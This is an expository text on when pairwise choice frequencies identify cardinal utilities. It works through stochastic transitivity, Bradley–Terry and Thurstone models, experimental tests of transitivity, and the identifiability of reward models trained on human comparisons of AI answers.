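A real dataset contains a finite number of answers and may have no midpoints. Suppose one rater's long-run frequencies for the three answers about the sky are P(a,c) = 0.89, P(a,b) = 0.78 and P(b,c) = 0.70.

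For three answers, strong stochastic transitivity is almost all that a utility of differences requires. It is necessary because, if a is at least as good as b and b at least as good as c, the utility gap between a and c is the sum of the other two gaps, so it can't be smaller than either. It is also sufficient if the three frequencies are all different and none is one half. Strong stochastic transitivity then rules out cycles, so we can label the answers a, b and c from best to worst, and it makes P(a,c) the largest of the three frequencies. We can therefore place b between a and c so that the larger of the other two frequencies gets the larger gap.

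Davidson and Marschak state the result without an exception for ties, but one of Ryan's examples shows that it needs one. In that example, frequencies cannot rise above 0.75. A rater might pick a over b with frequency 0.60, and pick each of them over c with frequency 0.75. Strong stochastic transitivity holds, but the tie at 0.75 implies that a and b have equal utility, while the frequency of 0.60 implies that they don't. To cover ties, we must add the condition that a and b have the same frequency against c only if the rater picks each over the other half the time.

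For the rater of the sky answers, the order P(a,c) > P(a,b) > P(b,c) > 1/2 requires

u(a) − u(c) > u(a) − u(b) > u(b) − u(c) > 0.

With u(a) = 1 and u(c) = 0, this becomes 1 > 1 − u(b) > u(b) > 0. The middle inequality requires u(b) < 1/2, and the other two both require u(b) > 0. So b can have any utility strictly between 0 and 1/2.

A ranking alone left t anywhere between 0 and 1, so the frequencies have halved the range. Only their order matters here, so a rater with frequencies of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.51, which are in the same order, would have the same range for t. If P(b,c) were larger than P(a,b), t would lie in the upper half, and if the two were equal, t would be exactly one half.

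For every value of t in the range, some increasing link function reproduces the frequencies exactly. For t = 0.1, the link function would have to rise from 0.50 to 0.70 over the first tenth of the distance from c to a, to 0.78 over the next eight tenths, and to 0.89 over the last tenth. The three frequencies cannot rule this out, though it may seem an odd way for choices to depend on utility. With the logistic link of the Bradley–Terry model, t is about 0.40.

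### Adding a fourth answer

Let d be another correct answer, clearer than b but not as clear as a. Suppose the same rater has these six frequencies:

| Pair | Frequency with which the rater picks the first answer |
|---|---|
| a over c | 0.89 |
| d over c | 0.80 |
| a over b | 0.78 |
| b over c | 0.70 |
| a over d | 0.67 |
| d over b | 0.63 |

The distance from c to a is 1, and it consists of three gaps: c to b, b to d, and d to a. The gap from c to b is the largest, because 0.70 is greater than both 0.67 and 0.63, so it must be more than a third of the total. It is still less than half, because 0.78 is greater than 0.70. Adding the fourth answer therefore narrows the range for t from (0, 1/2) to (1/3, 1/2), and every value in that range is possible. The new answer d has a utility between 1/2 and 3/4.

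A fourth answer helps most when it divides a large gap, as the midpoints do in the proof. If the gaps from b to d and from d to a had both been larger than the gap from c to b, t would have been below a third. But if d had been nearly as good as a, the order might have been P(d,b) > P(b,c) > P(a,d), and t could still have been anywhere between 0 and 1/2.

In economics, a quantity is partially identified when data narrow it to a range but not to a single value. Repeating the same choices does not narrow the range further. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, point out that two utilities that fit the same finite set of comparisons need not be positive affine transformations of each other. They found no simple general rule for how such utilities are related.

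Equal frequencies can determine the utility even in a finite set. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) studies when equalities and inequalities between differences are enough for this. Four answers have three gaps in utility between adjacent answers, so if we set the total of the gaps to 1, two independent equations between them determine all three. But no experiment can establish that two frequencies are exactly equal. With a hundred choices for each pair, the standard error of a frequency near 0.6 is about five percentage points, so a rater with observed frequencies of 0.60 and 0.63 for two pairs may or may not have equal underlying frequencies.

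### Contradictions among five or more answers

A finite set can satisfy the quadruple condition and still have no utility of differences. Four answers are too few for this to happen, but five are enough. Let v, w, x, y and z be five answers, from best to worst, and suppose a rater picks the answer in the row over the answer in the column with these frequencies:

| | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
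| v | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| w | | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| x | | | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| y | | | | 0.64 |

For any four of these five answers, some utility fits the choice frequencies. The quadruple condition therefore holds throughout the table, since it never involves more than four answers. But no utility fits all five. The utility gap between y and z would have to be larger than the gap between v and w (0.64 against 0.61), and the gap between x and y larger than the gap between w and x (0.58 against 0.55). Adding these gaps, x would have to be further above z than v is above x, but x is chosen over z less often (0.72) than v is chosen over x (0.75).

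If the set also had the intermediate answers that Debreu's theorem requires, such a contradiction would always come with a violation of the quadruple condition somewhere. In a finite set, we have to rule out these contradictions separately, using what are called cancellation conditions. We can write each comparison P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) as u(a) − u(b) − u(c) + u(d) ≥ 0. If every utility cancels when we add up a list of these inequalities, the total is 0, so none of them can be strict. The quadruple condition covers lists of two comparisons, but the table contains a list of three that breaks the rule.

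Some contradictions appear only in larger sets of options. Scott and Suppes describe ten options in two groups of five. The four steps between adjacent options in the lower group equal the four in the upper group, but in a different order, and yet the lower group as a whole spans a smaller difference than the upper group. They show that the remaining comparisons can be chosen so that a utility fits any nine of the options but not all ten. They then construct larger sets with the same defect, so no test that checks only groups of some fixed size is sufficient for all finite sets.

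In 1964 Dana Scott gave necessary and sufficient conditions for finite sets. Suppes explains in *Measurement* that they form an infinite list, like the conditions for additive utilities on finite sets. We don't need to go through the list to check a particular dataset. Davidson and Marschak note that putting the frequencies of n options in order gives n(n − 1)/2 inequalities in the n unknown utilities. Twenty answers give 190 inequalities, which a computer can check the way Fishburn suggests for additive utilities.

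Davidson and Marschak propose testing a sample of the options and, if it satisfies the quadruple condition, concluding with some confidence that the full set does too. Richness has to be justified by what we know about the options themselves. Their options were bets for sums of money, which can vary almost continuously, so they could reasonably assume that intermediate bets exist. That assumption is harder to justify for written answers.

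### What the theorem requires of answers to a prompt

Davidson and Marschak assume that every frequency lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the theorem applies only if no option in the set always beats another, even in pairs that are never tested. A rater who knows why the sky is blue may always pick either of two correct answers, a and b, over a wrong answer, c. P(a,c) and P(b,c) are then both 1, and the definition would make a and b equally good even if the rater usually prefers a to b. A developer could include only answers of similar quality, but would then learn nothing about how much worse the wrong answer is.

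Estimating the frequencies also requires many choices by the same rater. Twenty answers to one prompt form 190 pairs, so a hundred choices per pair would total 19,000, whereas ordinary comparison datasets record a single choice for most pairs. A rater who remembers picking answer a the first time may also pick it again to be consistent. This pushes the frequency towards 1 even though the difference between the answers has not changed, so an experimenter would have to spread the repetitions out or mix them with other prompts.

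Intermediate answers are probably easier to supply, since a language model can write as many variants of an answer as a developer wants. It could write versions between the clear answer a and the muddled answer b by muddling only one or two sentences, and versions between b and the wrong answer c by mixing true statements with false ones. Some of these changes may still produce large jumps in how often the rater picks one version over another, and then the developer knows the utilities of the answers on either side of the jump less precisely.

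The set doesn't have to be dense if its answers are evenly spaced in utility. Davidson and Marschak find that the utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation in this case too. Suppose a developer finds eleven answers such that the rater picks each one over the next one down 60 per cent of the time. By the quadruple condition, the frequency for any two of these answers then depends only on the number of steps between them, so the steps are equal in utility. Comparing b with the eleven answers shows which two it falls between, which locates its utility to within a tenth of the range from the worst answer to the best. Making the steps equal is difficult because a step with an observed frequency of 0.60 after a hundred choices could easily have a true frequency of 0.55 or 0.65. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes about 2,400 choices per step, or 24,000 for all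 ten steps.

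## The Bradley–Terry model and other assumptions about noise

A fourth answer narrowed the middle utility t to between 1/3 and 1/2, but a range remained because we allowed any increasing link function. If we assume a particular link function F, we can invert it and get each utility difference from a single frequency:

u(a) − u(b) = F⁻¹(P(a,b)).

Differences in utility are then exact even in a set of three answers. This requires an assumption about noise, meaning whatever makes a rater choose differently on different occasions.

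### The logistic and normal link functions

In the Bradley–Terry model, F is logistic, and its inverse is the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). The rater of the sky answers chose a over b with frequency 0.78 and b over c with frequency 0.70. The log-odds of these frequencies are 1.27 and 0.85, which give the earlier value of t = 0.40.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a different curve in 1927, based on an account of how noise arises. Each time a person considers an option, its perceived value is its utility plus a random error, and the person picks the option with the higher perceived value. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, their difference is also normal, and F is the cumulative normal distribution Φ. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that the same account yields the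 Bradley–Terry model if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is lopsided, unlike the normal. They also describe a version in which each rater is perfectly consistent and the randomness comes from drawing raters with different biases. This version gives the same formula, but it describes a population instead of a person.

The table applies three link functions to the same two frequencies. The third is a straight line, F(d) = 1/2 + d, included for contrast. Each function has its own unit, so only t and the last column can be compared across rows.

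| Link function | Gap from b to a | Gap from c to b | t | Predicted P(a,c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.27 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.892 |
| Normal | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.903 |
| Straight line | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.980 |

This rater actually picked a over c with frequency 0.89, which rules out the straight line and fits the logistic curve well. The estimate of t hardly depends on the curve here, because both frequencies are moderate, but it depends more on the curve when a frequency is extreme. If the rater picked b over c 99.9 per cent of the time and a over b 60 per cent of the time, the lower gap would be 17 times the upper one under the logistic link and 12 times under the normal.

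### Noise as the unit of utility

Once we fix the link function, the scores are unique up to an added constant. Their unit is therefore fixed too, which is more than a cardinal utility requires, but it is set by the size of the noise. In the Bradley–Terry model, two answers are one unit apart when the rater picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, however much the improvement is worth to the rater.

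Sun and colleagues represent a rater's ability by a number β, with P(a,b) = F(β(u(a) − u(b))). A rater with β = 0 chooses at random, and a rater with a very large β almost never picks the worse answer. Choices identify only the product of β and u. Suppose two raters have utilities (0, 1, 2) for c, b and a, but the first has β = 1 and the second, who reads more carefully, has β = 2. The first picks the better of two neighbouring answers 73 per cent of the time and the second 88 per cent. The standard formula gives the first rater scores of (0, 1, 2) and the second (0, 2, 4), as if the second cared twice as much about every improvement.

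The same confusion affects measures of data quality. Sun and colleagues calculate that raters pick the better answer in 67.5 per cent of comparisons if the utilities of the answers to a prompt are normally distributed and β times their standard deviation is 1. The share would be the same if the raters were twice as careful and the utilities were half as spread out.

The position t is a ratio of utility differences, so β cancels from it, but only if the noise is the same for every pair. Suppose the true steps from c to b and from b to a are both 1, so t should be 0.5. Answers b and c are nearly identical texts that differ in one fact, so the rater compares them with β = 2. Answer a is laid out differently from b, so the rater compares those two with β = 1. The frequencies are then 0.88 and 0.73, the log-odds are 2 and 1, and the formula gives t = 0.67. If the noise can vary freely from pair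 to pair, any utilities that rank the answers correctly could produce the observed frequencies. The assumption of equal noise therefore matters more for t than the choice between Thurstone's curve and the logistic.

### The product rule

A set of n answers has n(n − 1)/2 pairwise frequencies, but the model has only n − 1 free utility differences to fit to them, since the zero is arbitrary. The other (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 frequencies can be used to test the model. There are no such tests with two answers, one with three, and 171 with twenty.

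For the logistic link, the test on three answers has a simple form. Utility differences add, so log-odds must add and odds must multiply. The odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, which we can rearrange as

P(a,b)P(b,c)P(c,a) = P(b,a)P(c,b)P(a,c).

This is the product rule. The left side is the probability that a rater who judges each pair once, independently, picks a over b, b over c and c over a. The right side is the probability of the opposite cycle. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (Baldassi, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2023) treats the rule as a form of transitivity, because it permits cycles that arise from noise but requires both directions to be equally likely. For the rater of the sky answers, the two probabilities are 0.060 and 0.059. This rater's choices would therefore form a cycle about 12 per cent of the time, even though they fit the Bradley–Terry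 model almost perfectly.

If every frequency lies strictly between 0 and 1 and every three answers satisfy the product rule, the Bradley–Terry model fits the whole set. This follows from scoring each answer by its log-odds against any fixed answer r, because the product rule for x, y and r then makes the log-odds of x over y equal to the difference between their scores. Checking triples is therefore enough with the logistic link, whereas with an unknown link function a finite set could satisfy every test on four answers and still have no utility function that fits it.

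*Response Strengths and Choice Probability* (Bower, 1960) reports four early tests of the rule. In one, rats chose sugar over wheat 55 per cent of the time and wheat over casein, a milk protein, 70 per cent of the time. The rule predicts that they would choose sugar over casein 74 per cent of the time, and they did so 73.8 per cent of the time. In another, students compared colour schemes for cars. They preferred red and white to blue and grey 71 per cent of the time, and blue and grey to yellow and black 73 per cent of the time. The rule predicts that they would prefer red and white to yellow and black 87 per cent of the time, and the result was 89 per cent.

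These results are encouraging but weak evidence for the logistic curve in particular, because Thurstone's model is about as accurate. It predicts 74.2 per cent for the rats and 87.8 per cent for the students. Some of the frequencies also describe groups instead of individuals. In Bower's own rat experiment, for example, a separate group of rats faced each pair of rewards.

### Telling the two curves apart

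Suppose a rater picks a over b with frequency 0.731, and b over c with the same frequency. Under the logistic link, both utility differences are 1, so the difference between a and c is 2 and P(a,c) should be 0.881. Under the normal link, both differences are 0.616, so P(a,c) should be Φ(1.232) = 0.891.

The predictions are one percentage point apart. If we already knew the first two frequencies exactly, that gap would equal two standard errors after about 4,000 judgements between a and c. If we had to estimate all three, we would need about 8,000 judgements per pair, or 25,000 in total. Bower similarly concluded that accepting one theory over the other would take thousands of observations for each pair.

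Comparing answers that are further apart in utility distinguishes the logistic link from the normal link with fewer judgements. If each of five answers is chosen over the next with frequency 0.731, the logistic link predicts that the best will be chosen over the worst with frequency 0.982, and the normal link predicts 0.993. About 800 judgements per pair would separate these predictions by two standard errors. However, occasional misclicks can hide the difference. If the normal link were correct but the rater clicked the wrong button once in a hundred choices, the observed frequency would be about 0.98, as the logistic link predicts.

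Because choice frequencies are such weak evidence, Bower looked for evidence in the process of choosing. He described a rat at a fork in a maze that looks down one alley, then either enters it or turns back to the centre and looks again. Suppose the rat looks each way equally often, and each look leads it to enter with probability p for the first alley and q for the second. It then ends up in the first alley with probability p/(p + q), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The model also predicted how many times rats would look back and forth before choosing, and the counts from two groups of 15 rats closely matched the predictions. A person reading two long answers might go back and forth in a similar way, but the rats are poor evidence for that.

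### When the scores have finite estimates

So far we have assumed that we know the frequencies. With limited data, one answer may have won all its comparisons. Then, as with the rater who judged each pair once, a wider gap between its utility and the others' always fits the data better, so no finite estimate exists.

Kaufmann cites a condition from 1957 that rules this out, namely that the comparison graph is strongly connected. Suppose we draw an arrow from each answer to every answer it has beaten at least once. The graph is strongly connected if we can follow arrows from any answer to any other. An answer that has never lost violates the condition because no arrow leads to it, and an answer that has never won violates it because no arrow leads away from it. But the condition can hold even if a has won every comparison with c, as long as c has beaten b and b has beaten a at least once.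 A developer whose raters always prefer a right answer to a wrong one can therefore still estimate the distance between the two by adding answers of intermediate quality.

With unlimited data, the frequencies show which comparisons can go either way, and identifying utilities depends only on which answers those comparisons connect. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) show in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that when some comparisons are missing, the data identify utilities within each connected group of answers but place no constraint on the position of one group relative to another. Comparing a with b, b with c, and c with d is therefore enough to identify all four utilities.

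The chain can't test the model, though, because any three frequencies fit it. A test requires a cycle. If raters also compare d with a, the four frequencies must satisfy a longer version of the product rule, in which the product around the cycle is the same in both directions. In general, if every comparison can go either way, the number of independent tests is the number of pairs compared, minus the number of answers, plus the number of connected groups. An experimenter with a fixed budget has to choose between connecting more answers and checking the model on those already connected.

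Choices made with certainty break the connections. If a rater always picks a and b over c, but picks a over b only 70 per cent of the time, Baldassi and colleagues represent the choices with two utilities. One is ordinal and places c below a and b. The other follows the logistic formula, but applies only among answers that each have some chance of being picked over the others. It identifies the gap between a and b but not the distance to c, so t has no value.

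### Reward models and answers judged only once

Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the replies of competing language models, comes close to the classical setting. Sun and colleagues report that its data covered 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, the competitors are individual answers, and a typical answer appears in only one pair, which is judged once. N answers then form only N/2 pairs, while statisticians have shown that estimating N separate scores from random pairs requires at least on the order of N log N pairs.

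By the conditions above, such data determine little if every answer has its own score. The answers form N/2 connected groups of two, so the data don't fix any pair's position relative to another. The comparisons contain no cycles, so the data can't test the model. In each pair one answer has never lost, so even the gap within the pair has no finite estimate. Having raters rank nine answers to a prompt connects those nine, but the top answer still never loses, so its score has no finite estimate.

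Reward models avoid this problem by computing scores from features that answers share. In the simplest case, described in Liu and colleagues' survey, the score is a weighted sum of features, and training estimates the weights. Suppose the features are accuracy and clarity, each either 0 or 1. Across thousands of comparisons, raters pick the accurate answer 88 per cent of the time when two answers differ only in accuracy, and the clear one 73 per cent of the time when they differ only in clarity. Under the logistic link, accuracy then has a weight of 2 and clarity a weight of 1. The sky answers a, b and c score 3, 2 and 0, which puts b at t = 0.67, even if no rater has seen them.

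Here the frequencies come from many different pairs instead of many judgements of one pair. This works only if the pairs are alike. Readers of an explanation for children might value clarity twice as much as accuracy, which would put b at t = 0.33. If the features do not distinguish such explanations from other answers, the model uses the same weights for both kinds, and t for the sky answers reflects how raters judged answers to other prompts.

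Some weights can't be identified from any number of pairs. A feature that always has the same value for both answers in a pair, such as the language of the prompt, cancels from every difference, so its weight can be anything. In practice, the features are the thousands of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. Liu and colleagues give 4,096 for the smallest LLaMA model in their list, so identifying every weight would take at least 4,096 comparisons whose feature differences are linearly independent. The problem of infinite scores also recurs. If some set of weights ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up all the weights always improves the fit, so no finite weights fit best.

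A large network with adjustable features can usually rank all or nearly all of its training pairs correctly, so other influences must keep the scores finite. Kaufmann attributes this mainly to the smoothness of neural networks, which tend to give similar scores to similar inputs. In experiments with simulated raters whose true utilities were known, the gaps between an ordinary Bradley–Terry network's scores correlated with the true gaps, even when the raters never made mistakes. The frequencies of their choices then contained no information about the gaps, so the network presumably learned the spacing from trade-offs between attributes, much as in the additive theory. But the experiments used small networks and artificial items, and Kaufmann warns that strength learned this way can be weak and can depend on the model's assumptions.

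### Recent results on identification through features

Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained on comparisons can recover the true reward up to an added constant. They assume that choices follow the logistic link, that the reward is a smooth function of a fixed embedding (the list of numbers representing a prompt and answer), and that training comes close to the best possible fit. As the number of comparisons grows, the errors in the predicted score differences shrink to zero over most of the embedding space.

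The speed of this convergence is the weak point. The main factor in their error bound is proportional to n raised to the power

−(1 + α)β / ((1 + α)β + d),

where d is the length of the embedding, β now measures the smoothness of the reward, and α is a further regularity constant. With β = 2, α = 1 and d = 4,096, the exponent is about −0.001. Multiplying the number of comparisons by a million would reduce this factor by about 1.3 per cent. The bound covers the worst reward function that satisfies the assumptions, and learning may be much faster if human preferences depend on only a few directions in the embedding. But then it is the simplicity of the preferences, which the theorem does not assume, that makes the scores recoverable.

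Raising a frequency from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the log-odds by 0.04, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes them by 0.70. Because small errors in extreme frequencies therefore cause large errors in utility, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward. The test of the link function, however, needs the fewest comparisons when the answers are far apart.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, generalise connectivity to any class of score functions. Take two functions f and g that the network could represent. One quantity is how much they disagree, on average, about the score gaps in the compared pairs. Another is how much they disagree about the answers the developer cares about. Connectivity is the smallest possible ratio of the first to the second:

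λ = min over f, g of [mean squared disagreement on compared pairs] / [variance of f − g on the answers of interest].

If λ is zero because two functions agree on every compared pair but disagree about the answers of interest, no amount of data can decide between them. When each answer has its own score, λ is a standard measure of how well connected the comparison graph is, and it is zero if the graph falls into separate pieces. When the score is a weighted sum of features, λ measures how much the compared pairs vary in the feature direction they cover least. The bound that Pukdee and colleagues prove for the error in score differences is proportional to 1/λ, provided that the true scores belong to the class. (When no scores fit the frequencies, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation.)

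They also measured connectivity on real data. They trained four simple reward models on embeddings from Llama 3.1, each with 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, and tested all four on answers from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback. Another reward model supplied the correct choices for the test. The margin measures the gaps between the learned scores.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity to the test answers (× 10⁻⁴) | Test choices predicted correctly |
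|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity, which focus on safety, led to the least accurate models. But HH-RLHF had almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and led to slightly lower accuracy, and four datasets are too few to establish a pattern. The experiment also provides no direct evidence that better-connected data give a more accurate t, because accuracy measures only whether the model picks the right answer.

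They also show that comparisons can fit the Bradley–Terry model even when nobody has judged the answers. Suppose a developer independently takes one answer from a strong language model and one from a weak model, and always records the strong model's answer as the winner. Such data satisfy the formula exactly, and an answer's score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the strong model is to write it than the weak one. If the strong model writes answer a 30 per cent of the time and the weak one 5 per cent, a scores log 6, or 1.79. If both write b 10 per cent of the time, b scores 0. The gap of 1.79 is well identified, but it measures differences in how often the two models write each answer and contains no rater noise.

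*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons and how it affects later training, instead of treating its raw score as an absolute utility. It also cautions that inferences from comparisons are underdetermined outside the range of answers the data cover.

A developer does not need a utility to learn how often a new system's answers beat those of an older one. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) considers this win rate for systems that write several answers and return the one a reward model scores highest. Comparisons identify the win rate without the Bradley–Terry model or any other link function, as long as they cover the kinds of pairs that the two systems would produce. The win rate does not give the size of the improvement in utility.

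## Whether a single rater's choices are consistent enough

A rater who never changed their mind would reveal only a ranking, because every choice frequency would be 0 or 1. Measuring utility by frequency therefore requires some inconsistency, and it has to follow a pattern. We can work out how far apart the utilities are if the rater often reverses close choices and rarely reverses clear ones, but not if the reversals depend mainly on which two answers are shown together.

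### Five conditions, from weakest to strictest

If P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least one half, weak stochastic transitivity requires P(a,c) to be at least one half too. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires P(a,c) to be at least the smaller of the other two frequencies, and strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the larger. The quadruple condition is stricter still, and the product rule of the Bradley–Terry model is the strictest, since it allows only one value of P(a,c). The table shows what happens when P(a,b) is 0.70, P(b,c) is 0.60, and P(a,c) varies.

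| P(a,c) | Strictest condition that holds | Why the next one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | None | Weak transitivity requires at least 0.50 |
| 0.55 | Weak transitivity | Moderate transitivity requires at least 0.60 |
| 0.65 | Moderate transitivity | Strong transitivity requires at least 0.70 |
| 0.70 | Strong transitivity | The quadruple condition requires more than 0.70 |
| 0.75 | Quadruple condition | The product rule requires 0.778 |
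| 0.778 | Product rule | |

At 0.70 the quadruple condition fails only because P(a,b) and P(a,c) are tied, and no experiment can establish an exact tie. A failure that data could reveal requires four answers. Suppose these are w, x, y and z, from best to worst, with P(w,x) = 0.70, P(x,y) = 0.55, P(y,z) = 0.60, P(w,y) = 0.72, P(x,z) = 0.75 and P(w,z) = 0.80. Strong transitivity holds throughout. But because P(w,x) is greater than P(y,z), w is further above x than y is above z. So w should also be further above y than x is above z, which would make P(w,y) greater than P(x,z), but it is smaller.

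Weak transitivity is enough for an ordinal utility, which ranks one answer above another if the rater picks it more than half the time. A cardinal utility based on differences needs at least the quadruple condition. Using log-odds as the differences needs the product rule, and if that rule fails even slightly, the middle utility t depends on which two of the three frequencies are used to calculate it. In the row for 0.75, the three possible pairs give 0.23, 0.32 and 0.37. In the row for 0.65, they give −0.37, 0.32 and 0.66, and the negative value would place b below c.

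No real rater will satisfy the product rule exactly, so it helps to measure how far a rater departs from it. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) defines such a measure. Applied to log-odds, it is the largest error that remains after choosing the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds of every pair. For three answers, this error is one third of the amount by which the log-odds fail to add up. It falls from 0.48 in the top row of the table to 0.21 in the row for 0.65, 0.05 in the row for 0.75 and zero in the last row.

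### Cycles among wagers

Davidson and Marschak tested some of these conditions on 17 students from a logic class at Stanford. Each student made 319 choices between two wagers. Each wager had two possible outcomes, both small sums won or lost, and was decided by tossing a die marked to work like a coin. About a third of the choices were for real money. In a pilot study, students almost always repeated their earlier choice when they saw the same pair again, apparently because they remembered it, so no student saw the same pair twice in the main experiment.

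Davidson and Marschak had only one choice per pair, so they could not estimate any frequency and counted cycles instead. If a student chooses at random within each pair of three wagers, two of the eight possible sets of choices are cycles, so 25 per cent of triples should be cyclical. Assuming that all sets of frequencies that satisfy a given transitivity condition are equally likely, they calculated an expected rate of 13.75 per cent under strong transitivity and 18.75 per cent under weak transitivity.

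Each student compared the wagers in 76 triples, and the choices formed cycles in 10.4 per cent of them. A further 76 triples tested comparisons of utility differences. If a student values a coin toss at the average utility of its two outcomes, then choosing a toss between a and d over a toss between b and c implies that u(a) − u(b) is greater than u(c) − u(d). These comparisons can also form cycles, and did in 10.7 per cent of the triples. By Davidson and Marschak's decision rule, all 17 students satisfied weak transitivity in both tests, and 15 satisfied strong transitivity in each test.

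The pattern of cycles was also roughly what a utility would produce. Cycles made up 20 per cent of triples in which the wagers' average payoffs were within half a cent of each other, and 9 per cent of the rest. When a student's first two choices in a triple implied a third, the student made that choice 82 per cent of the time. Predictions that students would always take the higher average payoff were right 72 per cent of the time, and predictions based on a fixed taste for large or small risks were right 69 per cent of the time.

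These results rule out random choice, but they are weak evidence for strong transitivity because the number of cycles depends mostly on how noisy the choices are. A rater with P(a,b) = P(b,c) = 0.95 and P(a,c) = 0.90 violates strong transitivity but produces a cycle only 9 per cent of the time. A rater with frequencies of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65 satisfies it but produces a cycle 23 per cent of the time. Counting cycles would therefore lead us to accept strong transitivity for the first rater, who violates it, rather than the second. Davidson and Marschak also state that they tested only some of the quadruple condition's implications for triples, not the condition itself.

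Repeated choices allow a better test. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that researchers usually assume transitivity and look for evidence against it. With little data they will find none, but that does not show that transitivity holds. Toyoda's test instead assumes that weak transitivity fails, and rejects that assumption only if there is enough evidence. By the test's formula, the rater of the sky answers, with frequencies of 0.78, 0.70 and 0.89, would need to make roughly ten judgements per pair to establish weak transitivity. If all three frequencies were 0.55, the number would be about 420. Toyoda leaves a similar test for strong transitivity to future work.

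### Tversky's cycles and a rater with several rankings

The best-known evidence against weak transitivity comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00, with the chance rising slightly as the prize fell. Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a circle, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Eight students chose between each pair 20 times. Several mostly took the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours but the better chance when they were far apart, so their most frequent choices formed a cycle.

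A rater of AI answers could behave in the same way. Suppose each of five answers is slightly friendlier and slightly less accurate than the one before. The rater might ignore each small loss of accuracy and prefer the friendlier of any two neighbours, but still prefer the first answer to the last because the last is unacceptably inaccurate by comparison. However, Tversky designed his gambles to produce cycles, and he picked the eight students from a group of 18 after a preliminary session. His experiment shows that such cycles can occur, but not how common they are in ordinary choices.

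Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober questioned even the first conclusion in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), arguing that a person can violate weak transitivity without ever holding a cyclical preference. Suppose a rater has three equally frequent moods and ranks the answers a, b, c in the first, b, c, a in the second and c, a, b in the third. The rater then picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two thirds of the time, although the ranking in each mood is transitive.

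They proposed a different test. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so if a rater always chooses by some ranking, then

P(a,b) + P(b,c) + P(c,a) ≤ 2.

The frequencies in the top row of the table above add up to 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.85, so they pass this test even though they violate weak transitivity. Regenwetter and his colleagues reexamined data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the datasets were consistent with people switching between transitive rankings.

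This reanalysis defends the raters' rationality well, but it doesn't help to establish a cardinal utility. If a rater has several rankings, the frequencies show how often each one applies. A rater who chooses a over b two thirds of the time may be in a mood to value accuracy two thirds of the time, which does not measure how much better a is. We could recover t only if the overall frequencies across moods satisfied the quadruple condition, and transitivity within each mood does not ensure that.

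### Similar answers and answers that plainly dominate

Davidson and Marschak also made sure that neither wager on a card was better whichever way the die fell, by including both the highest and the lowest of the four sums in one of them. Otherwise, one wager would sometimes have dominated the other, and students would have chosen it every time, even if its advantage was only a cent.

Davidson and Marschak give an equivalent form of strong transitivity. If a rater picks a over b at least half the time, the rater must pick a over any third answer at least as often as b over that answer. Two answers that tie must therefore do equally well against every other answer. Suppose a and b are two different explanations of the colour of the sky that tie, and c is a copy of b with one typo. The rater picks b over c 95 per cent of the time but a over c only 52 per cent, because the typo hardly counts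 when the texts differ in other ways. This violates strong transitivity, which requires the two frequencies to be equal.

Tversky and Edward Russo studied this effect in *Substitutability and Similarity in Binary Choices* (1969). They found that people comparing the sizes of geometric figures could tell two sizes apart more reliably when the shapes were similar. Dominance has much the same effect. An answer that is slightly better in one respect and no worse in any other is easy to choose, so raters choose it often even though the difference in utility is small.

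The economists Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon proposed a model for such choices in *Moderate Utility* (2024). It divides each utility difference by a distance d(a,b), which is small when the options are easy to compare:

P(a,b) = F((u(a) − u(b)) / d(a,b)).

The distances must satisfy the triangle inequality, so d(a,c) is at most d(a,b) + d(b,c). If a is at least as good as b, and b at least as good as c, the utility gap between a and c equals the sum of the other two gaps. The ratio of utility gap to distance for a and c is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the other two ratios, which is moderate stochastic transitivity. He and Natenzon prove the converse, provided that moderate transitivity includes a small extra requirement about ties.

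Allowing for distance makes the model more realistic but leaves t much less certain. The rater of the sky answers chose a over b with frequency 0.78, b over c with frequency 0.70 and a over c with frequency 0.89, from which the Bradley–Terry model gave t = 0.40. If we keep the logistic curve but let the distances vary, each value of t implies three distances, and these satisfy the triangle inequality for every t from 0.16 to 0.64. We could narrow the range only by measuring the distances in some other way.

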